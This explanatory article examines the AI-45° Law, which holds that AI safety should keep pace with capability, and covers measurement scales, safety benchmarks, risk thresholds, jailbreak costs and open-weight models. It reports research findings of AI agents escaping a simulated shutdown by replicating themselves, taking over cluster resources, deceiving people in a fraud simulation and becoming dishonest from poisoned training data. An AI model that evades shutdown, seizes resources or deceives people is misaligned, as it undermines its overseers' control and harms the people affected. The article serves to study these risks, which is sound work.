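# The AI-45° Law: keeping AI safety in step with AI capability

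## What does the AI-45° Law say, and is equal pace the right goal?

The AI-45° Law is the principle that the safety and capability of AI systems should improve at about the same rate. Capability means how well a model performs tasks. Safety means how reliably it avoids harm, and under the law it also includes trustworthiness and agreement with human values. The name comes from a chart with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis, where progress at equal rates traces a line at 45 degrees.

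The principle comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute that builds its own large models and tests other developers' models for safety. Its director and chief scientist, Bowen Zhou, who is also a professor at Tsinghua University, presented the principle on 4 July 2024 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He and three colleagues set it out in a position paper that December.

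### The speech

Gao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *以共商促共享 以善治促善智*, covered the speech for the same day's *Xinmin Evening News*, a Shanghai newspaper. Zhou began with people's worries about AI, such as leaked data, forged content, bias, lost jobs and, further off, a loss of human control. He traced them to a single cause, the unbalanced development of AI. He then showed a chart with capability, which was growing exponentially, on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis. Under safety he listed the techniques developers use, including red-teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its faults), safety labels, guardrails and evaluations. He described these techniques as scattered, fragmented and late, because they come after the model, and said that AI development is limping.

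Zhou thought safety lagged behind capability because it received less investment. He compared the two on how systematic the research is, how much talent and computing power it has, and how strong the commercial incentives are, and judged safety to be far behind. The newspaper printed no figures for this comparison, so it is his judgement as the head of a large laboratory rather than a measurement.

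As a remedy, he proposed an approach that puts safety first and still lets performance grow over the long run. He called it the "AI-45° balance law" (the English name drops the word "balance"). Under this law, development should roughly follow the 45° line over the long term. It can fluctuate in the short term, but it must not stay below the line for long. Nor must it stay above the line for long, because that would hold back development and industrial use.

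The reason he gave fits only half of the rule. Xinhua Silk Road's *"AI-45° Law" balances safety, performance for sustainable global AI development* (2025), an English account from a year later, applies it to both sides, so that too little safety and too much would both hinder industry. That makes sense as a reason against too much safety, but one would expect the reason against too little to be based on danger, and the laboratory's researchers later gave one that was.

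### The paper

Yang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI-45° Law*, gave the idea its written form. Safety and capability should advance in parallel, at the same rate, with some tolerance around the line. To this they add two kinds of threshold. Red lines mark off a region below the diagonal and to the right of it, where a system has a great deal of capability and far too little safety to go with it. The risks there are intolerable and possibly irreversible, so no developer may enter. Yellow lines come earlier and work as warnings: once a model crosses one, its developer owes it stricter testing and stronger safeguards. (The paper's other half, a classification of safety methods called the Causal Ladder of Trustworthy AGI, concerns how to reach the line and not where the line is.)

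The paper leaves out only one thing from the speech, Zhou's explicit warning against staying above the line. The omission matters because the warning implies that a developer can have too much safety. Without it, the principle requires safety to at least keep up with capability but sets no upper limit.

Later papers include the upper limit. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *R²AI*, another position paper from the laboratory with Zhou among its authors, write that rising above the line "may unnecessarily stall innovation". They also supply the missing reason for the lower limit, which is that persistent dips below the line raise the risk of catastrophic misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue aims their makers did not intend. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph on AI that acts in places like laboratories and power plants, also adopts the two-sided principle, in which neither capability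 nor safety persistently outpaces the other. It therefore makes sense to treat the upper limit as part of the law and the December 2024 wording as the exception.

Despite its name, the AI-45° Law is a recommendation, so AI development can depart from the line, as Zhou complained it does, without refuting it. *SafeWork-R1* (2025), the laboratory's report on a model it trained with the principle in mind, calls it a guiding principle, as do Yang and colleagues. Yang and colleagues report no experiment in their paper and leave empirical validation to future work. They also put no units on the axes, which is awkward for a principle named after an angle, since stretching either axis changes the angle.

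So the AI-45° Law is advice, and the thing to find out is whether it is good advice.

### Equal rates preserve the gap

If safety starts behind capability, as Zhou assumes, and both rise by the same amount each year, the gap between them never changes. A model that scores 60 for capability and 20 for safety on a common scale goes to 70 and 30, then to 80 and 40, with safety still 40 points behind. If "the same rate" means the same percentage growth, the gap widens. When both scores double from 60 and 20 to 120 and 40, the gap grows from 40 points to 80. The percentage reading is plausible, since Zhou drew capability as an exponential curve.

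The best reply is that 45° describes both a direction of travel and a position on the chart, the diagonal where safety equals capability. A developer below the diagonal has to improve safety faster than capability until it gets there, and only then keep the two at equal pace. Zhou's rule against staying below the line for long fits this reading, as do the red lines, which mark off a region of the chart rather than a speed.

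This seems to save the principle, but it also changes it. When one side has a head start, as in the situation Zhou described, progress at equal rates doesn't bring the two sides level. Taken literally, the December 2024 wording would therefore preserve the imbalance he was complaining about. "Catch up first, then keep pace" would state more clearly what he appears to want.

### Keeping pace may still leave too little safety

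Safety engineers usually ask whether a system is safe enough, and proportions don't settle that. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, borrow a way of counting reliability in nines. If a system succeeds with probability p, it has k nines, where

k = −log₁₀(1 − p)

so 90% reliability is one nine and 99.99% is four.

This scale can give the 45° line a definite meaning, at least in a toy case. A system that fails once in 1,000 uses (three nines), with each failure doing $1 million of damage, causes an expected $1,000 of damage per use. If a more capable system does $10 million of damage per failure but has one more nine of reliability, the expected damage is still $1,000 per use. So if equal pace means adding one nine of safety for each tenfold rise in the damage a system could do, it keeps risk at whatever level it started at and does not reduce it.

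A constant risk may be acceptable for small, repairable harms, but not for a catastrophe that can happen only once. With a steady 1% chance each year, the chance of getting through a century is about 37%, and it keeps falling after that. Hendrycks and Mazeika conclude that no level of reliability is high enough to stop at for existential risks, which could permanently curtail humanity's potential. In their simplified model, each extra nine of reliability (going from 99% to 99.9%, for example) makes the average time before such a catastrophe ten times longer. This suggests a path steeper than 45°, with safety improving faster than capability and no obvious date for slowing down.

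Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) also propose an absolute standard in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* in May 2024. They want developers to carry the burden of proof by making a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks stay within acceptable limits set by governments. A model could fail this test even if its safety had kept perfect pace with its capability. Bengio and colleagues point out that safety is easier to show when a system can't do much, so a weak model could pass with hardly any safety work behind it.

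A defender of the 45° line has two answers. First, the principle also sets an absolute limit through its red lines. Second, one could define the safety axis by how much safety each level of capability requires, so that the diagonal marks sufficient safety. The principle is then hard to dispute, but only because it leaves open the difficult question of how much safety a given capability needs.

The definition also makes the tolerance for short-term dips harder to defend. Dropping below "enough" for a few months does little harm if people can repair the damage afterwards. Sun and colleagues accept temporary deviations from the line, but also warn that a single catastrophic failure of an advanced system could be irreversible. These positions are compatible only if the red lines prevent such a failure, so the lines must be in the right place and developers must notice when they are close to them.

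### Can there be too much safety?

Zhou has kept defending the upper limit. In *上海人工智能实验室主任周伯文：中国在全球AI治理中展现大国担当*, Fan and Jiang (2026) report a July 2026 interview in which he rejected the picture of development and safety as a tug-of-war and compared them to mountain climbing instead. He said that every step up needs safe footing, and that climbers should neither ignore the risks to reach the summit nor stand still for the sake of safety. This view is consistent with Chinese policy. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) from TC260, the country's national cybersecurity standards committee, gives development and safety equal weight and then names promoting AI innovation as the first priority.

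A decent argument for advancing capability as well as safety is that capability brings benefits, including to safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika grant that a more intelligent model can more easily avoid failures. The philosopher Nick Bostrom went further in *Existential Risks* (2002), an early paper on threats to human survival. He argued that getting superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) early is desirable, despite its dangers, because it would help to reduce other risks. If that is right, a society that perfects the safety of weak systems and never builds strong ones gives up real benefits.

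But this is an argument against moving slowly or devoting too many resources to safety. A model that is safer than its capability requires does no damage in itself. The damage comes from whatever its developer gave up to make it that safe, which is sometimes very little.

A diagram by Hendrycks and Mazeika helps explain the disagreement. It compares a starting model, A, with model B, which is safer but no more capable, and model C, which is both safer and more capable. They prefer B because greater capability can help or harm safety, so C's overall effect is unclear. On Zhou's chart, the move from A to B goes straight up, while the move from A to C follows the 45° direction if its gains in safety and capability are equal. A developer that kept making moves like B would end up above the line, which would violate the two-sided rule. Hendrycks and Mazeika want researchers to raise the ratio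 of safety to capability, whereas under the AI-45° Law that ratio should become stable.

The two positions are closer than the diagram suggests, because Hendrycks and Mazeika are advising only safety researchers. They expect everyone else to keep advancing capability, and they call a "safety vs. capabilities" framing counterproductive. If safety researchers move up the diagram while everyone else moves right, the field as a whole could travel at 45°. Still, the ceiling looks like the weakest part of the principle. A limit on the burden that safety places on industry would address Zhou's worry without treating safety itself as the problem.

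### Slowing capability also leads to the line

A developer below the diagonal can reach it by speeding up safety or slowing down capability. The model that scored 60 on capability and 20 on safety, for example, has a gap of 40 points. If both scores rise by 10 points a year, the gap never closes. If safety rises by 10 points a year and capability by only 5, the gap closes in eight years, and if capability stops rising, it closes in four.

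Several American proposals from 2026 take this approach. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported on "Pacing the Frontier", a statement in which employees of the leading laboratories asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if necessary. Earlier the same month, Axios' *First look* (2026) described a plan from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, to delay superintelligence until 2040. The group's *How to pace the US frontier* describes one possible mechanism, in which the government would require companies to devote minimum shares of their computing power to outside customers and to safety research. Companies could use the rest for capability research, so a customer share of 100% would amount to a pause.

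Zhou clearly wanted developers to close the gap by raising safety, not by halting capability for years. But his chart doesn't rule out a slowdown. A developer below the diagonal that pauses capability while improving safety moves straight up towards the line, and the ceiling matters only once it has crossed the line. If safety is as far behind as Zhou thinks, his chart gives developers a reason to slow down for a while.

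A better objection to slowing down is that delay carries its own risks. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a laboratory that starts with 50% of its computing power in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% in serving customers (*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, 2026). In the model, some danger builds up with every month that a capable system is in use, and some comes with each step up in capability, however long the step takes. Slower capability research gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate before each step, but also adds months of exposure at each level.

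In Gan's baseline case, where development at full speed ends in catastrophe 75% of the time, moving computing power from customers to safety cuts the risk to 51% without delaying any capability. The best rule he tested that also cut capability research lowered the risk by less than one percentage point more. This gives some support to Zhou's preference for raising safety over slowing capability, but it depends on Gan's scenario, which he builds from judgements about risk. In his model, slowing research also becomes the better way to get extra safety work if customers have already given up a lot of computing power.

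The 51% figure also depends on spending heavily on safety early, because what a laboratory learns early protects it against every later hazard. This seems closer to getting safety ahead of capability first than to keeping the two at an even pace throughout.

### Forerunners and rivals

In the same 2002 paper, Bostrom argued for developing protective technologies before dangerous ones, which he called differential technological development. He doubted that governments could reliably ban a technology with large commercial potential. But he thought people could influence the order in which technologies arrive, and should try to slow the dangerous ones and speed up those that protect against them. Vaccines should come before biological weapons, for example, and defences against destructive nanotechnology before many independent powers can build it. He called developments that advance offence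 and defence equally "neutral" from a security perspective, unless responsible countries make them. A 45° path is roughly this neutral case, so it falls short of what Bostrom wanted, though the comparison is loose because capability is not the same as offence.

Bengio and colleagues call on major technology companies and public funders to put at least a third of their AI research and development budgets into safety and ethical use. This target directly addresses Zhou's complaint about investment and, unlike a 45° line, could already be checked by anyone with access to the accounts. But spending more on safety doesn't guarantee progress. Bengio and colleagues say themselves that more computing power alone can improve capability but won't solve safety problems, which may need breakthroughs that nobody can schedule. A company could therefore meet the one-third target every year while safety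 fell further behind capability.

Thresholds are another alternative. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposes specifying which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks and how much of each is too much. A company that passes a threshold would face incentives to shift resources into safety or into spreading existing AI more widely. Below the threshold nothing happens, whatever the ratio of safety to capability. Bengio and colleagues ask companies for similar "if-then" commitments, and the yellow and red lines of the 2024 paper are thresholds of a similar kind. Thresholds may well be more useful than the diagonal, because a developer can act on one before anyone agrees on a common scale for safety and capability.

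The most demanding rival to the equal-pace goal is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, released on 22 October 2025. By the institute's count, it soon had almost 65,000 signatures. The text, reprinted in full in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that the work will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. No rate of progress in safety would meet these conditions by itself, and Zhou's chart does not measure public support.

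That position has support in more than one country. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, appeared at the same session as Zhou in July 2024. According to Gao and colleagues, he named the threat to human existence as one of the two AI risks that concern scientists most. He also co-wrote the *Science* paper and signed the statement.

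## How could the balance between safety and capability be measured?

A 45° line is meaningful only if both axes have units, and Yang and colleagues specified none. Suppose that over a year a model's capability score rises from 40 to 60 and its safety score from 50 to 60. The slope is 10/20, or 0.5, which gives an angle of about 27°, so under the AI-45° Law the developer is neglecting safety. But if someone rescales the capability test so that the same improvement counts as 10 points, the slope becomes 1 and the angle 45°, and the developer meets the law's standard without any change to the model.

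Rescaling can change the angle of any path on which both scores rise. One fix is to measure each gain in standard deviations of the scores across models, but the angle then depends on which models are compared. For example, adding a few models that are much weaker than the rest but about as safe widens the spread of capability scores, so the same capability gain counts for less and every path looks steeper.

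### Percentages and prices

A second problem is that many safety scores are percentages, so the same one-point gain can represent very different reductions in failures. A model that goes from refusing 98% of harmful requests to refusing 99% has halved its failures, while one that goes from 50% to 51% has removed one failure in fifty.

Log-odds separate the two cases. If p is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, then

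log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

Moving from 98% to 99% adds about 0.70, while moving from 50% to 51% adds about 0.04, so the first counts more than 17 times as much. Near the top of the range, the scale works much like counting nines of reliability, with each extra nine adding about 2.3.

The choice of scale can change the verdict on a developer. If a model's capability rises from 40% to 60% while its safety rises from 90% to 95%, the slope in percentage points is 0.25 and the angle is 14°, far below the 45° line. In log-odds, the slope is 0.92 and the angle is 43°, nearly on the line. Log-odds seem better for refusals, because what matters is how many harmful requests get through. But a model that never fails in 100 attempts gets an infinite log-odds score, even though a model with a true failure rate of 3% would also have no failures in 100 attempts about one time in twenty.

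Another option is to measure safety by how much it costs to break a model's safeguards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, compares four leading models this way. The testers found no universal jailbreak (a single method that defeats the safeguards across many requests) for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol that would cost less than about $14,000. Breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro or Grok 4.5 cost less than $300.

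Safety could be measured by the dollar cost of breaking a model's safeguards, and capability by the length of the tasks the model can complete, neither of which has an upper limit. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a risk report from Shanghai AI Laboratory, cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that this length has been doubling about every seven months. On a graph that counts doublings on both axes, a 45° line would mean that the cost of breaking a model's safeguards doubles whenever the length of its tasks doubles. A doubling is the same in dollars or yuan, hours or minutes, so the choice of units doesn't affect the slope.

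This is probably the most promising way to give the angle a meaning, but it covers only misuse. A model can be expensive to jailbreak and still deceive the people it works for. There is also no reason to think it is enough for the cost of jailbreaking to double each time task length doubles.

### The gap needs a common zero

Even with good units, the slope doesn't show how far safety is behind capability, and that gap is harder to measure. Suppose a model starts at 50 for capability and 30 for safety, and gains 10 on each. If testers had used an easier safety test on which every model scores 20 points higher, the slope would still be 1 but the gap would disappear. To tell whether safety is keeping pace, people need to agree on how much safety progress matches a given amount of capability progress. They can't tell whether it has caught up until they also agree on what safety score is high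 enough for a given capability score.

### Do safety tests measure safety?

A safety axis is useful only if it measures something that capability doesn't already determine. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the benchmarks (fixed sets of test items) in common use at the time met this condition. Hendrycks and Mazeika, who had earlier urged researchers to improve safety relative to capability, co-wrote the paper.

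The researchers first gave each model a capability score. They collected results on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, put them on the same scale, and used principal component analysis to find the direction along which the models differed most. For 26 chat models, that direction accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how well each safety ranking agreed with the capability ranking. A correlation of 100% means the same order, 0% means no relation, and −100% means the reverse order. Because this method uses only ranks, it avoids the problem of units.

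| What a high score means | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Understands long texts (used in research on supervising AI) | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Recognises everyday ethical norms | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoids common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Gives good answers in conversation | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Treats groups alike in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Resists jailbreaks written by people | HarmBench | −31.4% |
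| Doesn't repeat the user's own view | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so the first four safety benchmarks in the table correlated with capability at least as strongly as the capability benchmarks did with each other. Ren and colleagues put about half of the safety benchmarks in this group. They named the resulting danger safetywashing, or presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety.

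Sometimes the formula is to blame. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. One common measure of this, the Brier score, is the sum of two parts:

Brier score = E[(a − c)²] + E[a(1 − a)]

Here c is the model's confidence, a is the share of answers it gets right at that confidence, and E is the average. A lower score is better. Only the first part measures calibration, while the second shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. A model that always has 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time scores 0.24, while one that always has 99% confidence and is right 99% of the time scores about 0.01, although both are perfectly calibrated. Ren and colleagues found that Brier scores had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy in chat models, compared with 20.1% for calibration error alone.

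This is a serious problem for a 45° plot. If the safety axis consists of tests like ETHICS and TruthfulQA, a developer can raise its safety score just by training larger models, whereas doing so would lower its score on tests like Sycophancy and WMDP. Averaging both kinds of test could produce almost any slope, depending on the weights. A fairer plot would show how much safer a model is than others of equal capability, but that would only compare developers with each other, and all of them could be unsafe.

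A property with a high correlation can still matter for safety, and it is good news if a benchmark that captures such a property improves with scale. Ren and colleagues conclude that researchers should work on problems that scale won't fix. Their figures come from older models such as Llama-3 70B, and newer training methods may have changed the pattern.

Later work makes a single relationship between safety and capability look even less likely. In *ForesightSafety Bench*, Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models on 94 kinds of risk. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, which is tuned for long reasoning, was less safe on several measures than the ordinary DeepSeek-V3.2, but Gemini 3 Flash Preview resisted harmful requests much better than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Tong and colleagues take the DeepSeek result as support for a trade-off between performance and safety, though one pair of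 models is limited evidence for that. Their broader finding, that safety doesn't simply follow capability from one version to the next, is better supported.

They also found that jailbreak attacks changed the safety rankings. Llama models had looked robust under direct requests but failed at least several times as often under attack, while some Claude models failed less often than they had under direct requests. A model's height on the chart therefore depends on whether the testers use jailbreaks.

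Whether more capable models are safer also depends on the risk. At a forum in September 2026, Shao Jing of Shanghai AI Laboratory described a simulation of financial fraud in which more capable models deceived people more successfully. In another experiment, weaker open models took over more of a computer cluster's resources than Claude did because they were "not smart enough", Lü Qian (2026) reported in *从“说错话”到“做错事”，AI安全焦点正在转移* for the business news outlet Yicai.

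### Thresholds in place of a slope

To use a threshold, testers only have to decide, for each risk, which result is bad enough to require action. They don't have to decide how much safety would offset a given increase in capability. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve developers with published safety policies and lists capability thresholds among the features those policies share.

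Shanghai AI Laboratory also takes this approach, in a framework it wrote with Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety social enterprise. The laboratory first applied the framework in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (July 2025), the first edition of its risk report. The analysis of each risk covers the deployment environment, the threat source and the enabling capability. For a cyberattack, these might be a company network, a criminal group and a model's skill at writing working attack code. The same skill poses much less risk in a sealed test system that only researchers can use.

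From such combinations the laboratory derives two kinds of line. Red lines are unacceptable outcomes, and yellow lines are concrete threat scenarios that could lead to them. The lines create three zones:

- In the green zone, developers can deploy a model routinely but must keep monitoring it.
- In the yellow zone, they need stronger safeguards and must control deployment.
- In the red zone, they must suspend development, deployment or both until they have reduced the risk adequately.

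The laboratory tested 18 models in seven risk areas in 2025, and none crossed a red line. It also warned that newly released models were gradually scoring lower on safety in cyber offence, persuasion and collusion. Liu and colleagues' version 1.5, dated 15 February 2026, updates five of the areas and adds 13 newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. AI45Lab's project web page, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, lists this version as current.

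| Risk area | July 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | No model past the yellow line | Limited success in harder attack scenarios |
| Biological and chemical | Most models possibly yellow | No update |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models yellow | Recent reasoning models more persuasive than earlier ones |
| Deception and scheming | Most green, some reasoning models yellow | Dishonesty can spread when only 1–5% of training data is bad |
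| Uncontrolled AI research | No model past the yellow line | Agents drift into unsafe habits as they gather memories and tools |
| Self-replication | Most green, some reasoning models yellow | Few models escape a simulated shutdown |
| Collusion | No zone assigned | No update |

Liu and colleagues judge current risks to be "manageable" but call for closer monitoring. Their summary table no longer assigns zones, so it doesn't show whether any of the newer models moved from green to yellow. They considered only models available by 31 January 2026, which leaves out Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They also concede that their testers may not have drawn out everything the models could do. A model could therefore get a green result because it wasn't tested thoroughly enough.

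The self-replication test shows how hard it can be to decide what counts as safe. Liu and colleagues told each AI agent to keep its service running on a computer cluster while an automated process kept shutting down its copies. Full success meant setting up a new, separate deployment that the process would not touch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this in 70% of runs without extended thinking, and DeepSeek-V3 in 50%. Fourteen of the 21 model variants never managed it. (All of these models date from the 2025 report, so the result is a new test of old models.)

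Escaping was the right way to do the assigned job, but it was also the behaviour the test was meant to detect, so a high score indicates both competence and danger. A low score is not reassuring by itself either. Llama 3.1 8B never replicated, but it also failed at the first step, which was to check the state of its own service. Liu and colleagues summarise the earlier replication experiment as showing that capability alone does not determine the risk, since some highly capable models stayed within their limits and others of similar ability did not.

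### Two meanings of "red line"

The risk report states that it follows the AI-45° Law, but it assigns a model to a zone for each risk, based on the model's behaviour in tests of that risk. Its red lines therefore differ from the region below the diagonal that Yang and colleagues marked off on their 2024 chart. A model has only one position on that chart, but in the risk report it can be green for cyber offence and yellow for persuasion at the same time.

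The two definitions can give different results. A model that scores 90 for both capability and safety is on the diagonal, outside the red region. If it could still give a terrorist decisive help with a biological weapon, the risk report's method would put it in the red zone. The definitions match only if one intolerable ability is enough to make the overall safety score low, and averaging many tests doesn't have that effect.

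Yang and colleagues took five dangers from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists: autonomous replication or improvement, power-seeking, help with weapons, cyberattacks and deception. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) finds nearly the same five in current red-line initiatives. Agreement on the dangers is therefore fairly broad, but setting a limit for each is harder.

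In the 2026 interview study *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, participants disagreed about whether red lines work. One former researcher at a leading laboratory thought a red line made "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Even supporters saw a problem with specifying red lines, because a more precisely defined threshold, such as a benchmark score, is a worse proxy for the danger it represents.

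A better threshold would limit the expected harm itself, as nuclear regulators do when they estimate the chance of a reactor accident. Engineers can list most of the ways a reactor can fail, but nobody can do that for a general-purpose AI system in an open-ended environment. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that there is still no consensus on how best to model AI risk. For now, developers have to base their thresholds on test results and judge for themselves how much danger each result represents.

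## Does safety lag behind capability?

The AI-45° Law assumes that safety has fallen behind capability, but the only evidence Yang and colleagues offered in 2024 was a description of safety work as reactive, fragmented and added after developers have built the model. This may well be true, though it is about how developers work, not how safe their models are. A laboratory that patches its models late could still be making them safer quickly. Zhou's point about investment has the same weakness, because it compares effort rather than results.

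Capability is easier to measure. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026 it estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Claude Fable 5.2 then set a record of 174, according to *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026. That was five points above the previous record, or about four months of progress at the earlier rate. Capability is therefore rising fast, but the index doesn't measure safety, so it can't show whether safety is rising more slowly.

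In September 2025, Sun and colleagues charted models' capability scores against their safety scores, using data from the website aiben.ch. The capability scores were higher. This is consistent with the laboratory's complaint but can't establish it, since an easier safety test could have closed the gap. Tracking both scores over time on the same tests would be more informative.

### Concordia AI's risk index

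Concordia AI, which co-wrote the laboratory's risk framework, tracks both capability and safety over time. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform started with models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The latest results, published in August 2026 in Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*, showed that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. The most recent quarterly report, for the first three months of 2026, found that safeguards against misuse were improving while loss-of-control safety stagnated.

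The platform's risk index can rise a lot even while safeguards improve, because it depends on capability as well as safety. The platform covers cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. In each area, a model gets a capability score for skills that could do harm, such as exploiting software vulnerabilities, and a safety score for behaviour that prevents harm, such as refusing dangerous requests. The index rises with the capability score and falls with the safety score.

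A toy version of such an index multiplies capability by the shortfall in safety:

risk = capability × (100 − safety) / 100

A model that scores 50 for capability and 60 for safety then has a risk of 20. If its successor scores 65 for capability and the same for safety, the risk rises by 30% to 26. If safety also improves to 65, the risk still rises, to about 23. Safety would have to reach about 69 to keep the risk at 20. In this example, about nine points of safety offset 15 points of capability, so keeping risk constant wouldn't require a 45° path.

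New tests or a new formula could also account for part of the severalfold rise, since Concordia AI had launched version 2.0 of the platform only in July.

Its first report, on the third quarter of 2025, describes a smaller rise. Over the previous year, the highest risk index went up by 50% in loss of control, 38% in biology, 31% in cyber offence and 17% in chemistry. These figures track the highest index that any model had reached so far, which can never fall. If fourteen developers made their models much safer and the fifteenth released one with a higher risk index than any before it, the figure would still rise. The figures are therefore a poor guide to how the typical model is changing, but a better guide to the danger from misuse, since a criminal can pick the least safe model.

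A comparison in the same report supports the laboratory's premise more directly. Reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, had far higher capability scores than other models but about the same safety scores. On Zhou's chart, a line from the other models to the reasoning models would be almost horizontal. Reasoning models also made up most of the models that no other model beat on both capability and safety, because they were more capable, though less safe. A comparison between groups doesn't prove that reasoning itself caused safety to lag, but one would expect this pattern if developers had put most of their effort into capability.

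The capability gains in cyber offence were large. Within a year, the top score rose from 55.4 to 91.7 on a test of exploiting vulnerabilities, and from 25 to 40 on CyBench, a set of hacking challenges. Meanwhile, many models did badly on tests of safeguards and honesty:

| Test | Models that did well | Models that did badly |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful biology requests (SciKnowEval) | 40% refused over 80% of them | 35% refused fewer than half |
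| Refusing harmful biology requests (SOSBench-Bio) | 15% refused over 80% | 35% refused under 20% |
| Refusing harmful chemistry requests (SOSBench-Chem) | 30% refused over 80% | 25% refused under 40% |
| Resisting jailbreaks (StrongReject) | 40% scored above 80 | 20% scored below 60 |
| Honesty (MASK) | Four models scored above 80 | 30% scored below 50 |

These low levels of safety do not by themselves show that safety lags behind capability. In chemistry, refusal rates had barely improved over the year, but capability had also risen only slightly, so safety was roughly keeping pace even though it was still poor. The two biology tests also give quite different results for the same quality, so the size of any gap depends on the choice of test.

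### Safeguards against misuse

The clearest evidence against a general lag comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of tests by a government body with access to more than 30 leading systems. The institute compared two models released six months apart and found that, for certain kinds of malicious request, one model's safeguards took 40 times as much expert effort to break as the other's. It presents this as a sign that the best safeguards are getting stronger.

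Capability rose more slowly over a comparable period. The institute estimates that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubles about every eight months. That is less than one doubling in six months, whereas a fortyfold increase is more than five. On a chart that counts doublings on both axes, these figures would give a path at about 82°, far steeper than 45°.

That angle describes a best case, though. It comes from one pair of models and the kinds of request their developers guard against most heavily. The institute also found that safeguards vary a good deal between models and that every system it tested had vulnerabilities. Its figures cover models up to October 2025.

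Concordia AI's 2025 results also suggest that safety has kept pace with capability for some developers. The GPT and Claude families kept consistently low risk indices in all four areas, and only these two families always scored above 80 for resisting jailbreaks. If a family becomes more capable while its risk index stays level, its safety must have improved enough to compensate. The indices of three Chinese families, DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax, rose early and then fell in cyber offence, biology and chemistry. But the index rose sharply for xAI's Grok models in loss of control and for Tencent's Hunyuan models in biology.

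High capability and low risk can therefore go together. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* gives another example. In late 2025, the new Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest score on the center's risk index, and Anthropic was advertising the model's high coding scores. The center called it the safest frontier model at the time and noted that safety varied widely among its rivals.

Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacking models, publishes more recent safety test results in its public *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. It tested two models from November 2026 with requests for help with chemical weapons. A single attempt bypassed the safeguards of GPT-6.2 Astra 1.4% of the time and those of Gemini 4 Neon 5.7% of the time. Attackers can try repeatedly, and if attempts were independent, at least one of ten would succeed about 13% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 44% of the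 time against Gemini 4 Neon. Real attempts are not independent, and developers can ban users who keep trying, so the true figures could be higher or lower.

### Open-weight models

Banning users works only if the developer controls access to the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can run the model on their own computers without the filters that the developer's service would apply.

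Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) shows how much difference those filters make. DeepSeek commissioned the study, but Concordia AI designed and ran the tests, and DeepSeek had no say over the findings. On ordinary requests, the model was substantially safer than its predecessor from April. Its dangerous capabilities were below those of the best closed and open-weight models in all five areas tested.

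When the testers adapted their jailbreaks to the model, its safety scores dropped by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the risk. Additional guardrails restored between 18 and 47 points, with the largest gain in biology. With these guardrails, the model was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models, but someone who downloads the model can leave them out. Concordia AI concludes that a model with weaker dangerous capabilities isn't necessarily less risky to deploy.

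The same model can be fairly safe on DeepSeek's servers and much less safe when someone else hosts it. The lower score matters because open-weight models trail closed models in capability by only four to eight months, according to estimates cited by the UK AI Security Institute. Even excellent safeguards on a closed model may therefore give society less than a year before a similarly capable model is available without them.

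The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by a large international group of experts, raises the same concern. According to a summary by the law firm Trowers & Hamlins, gaps in safeguards are most persistent for open-weight models, which are harder to monitor and whose protections are easier to remove. The experts add that theft or leaks could put closed models in the same position. Overall, they judge that risk management is improving but remains insufficient, while capabilities are advancing faster than expected.

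### Loss of control

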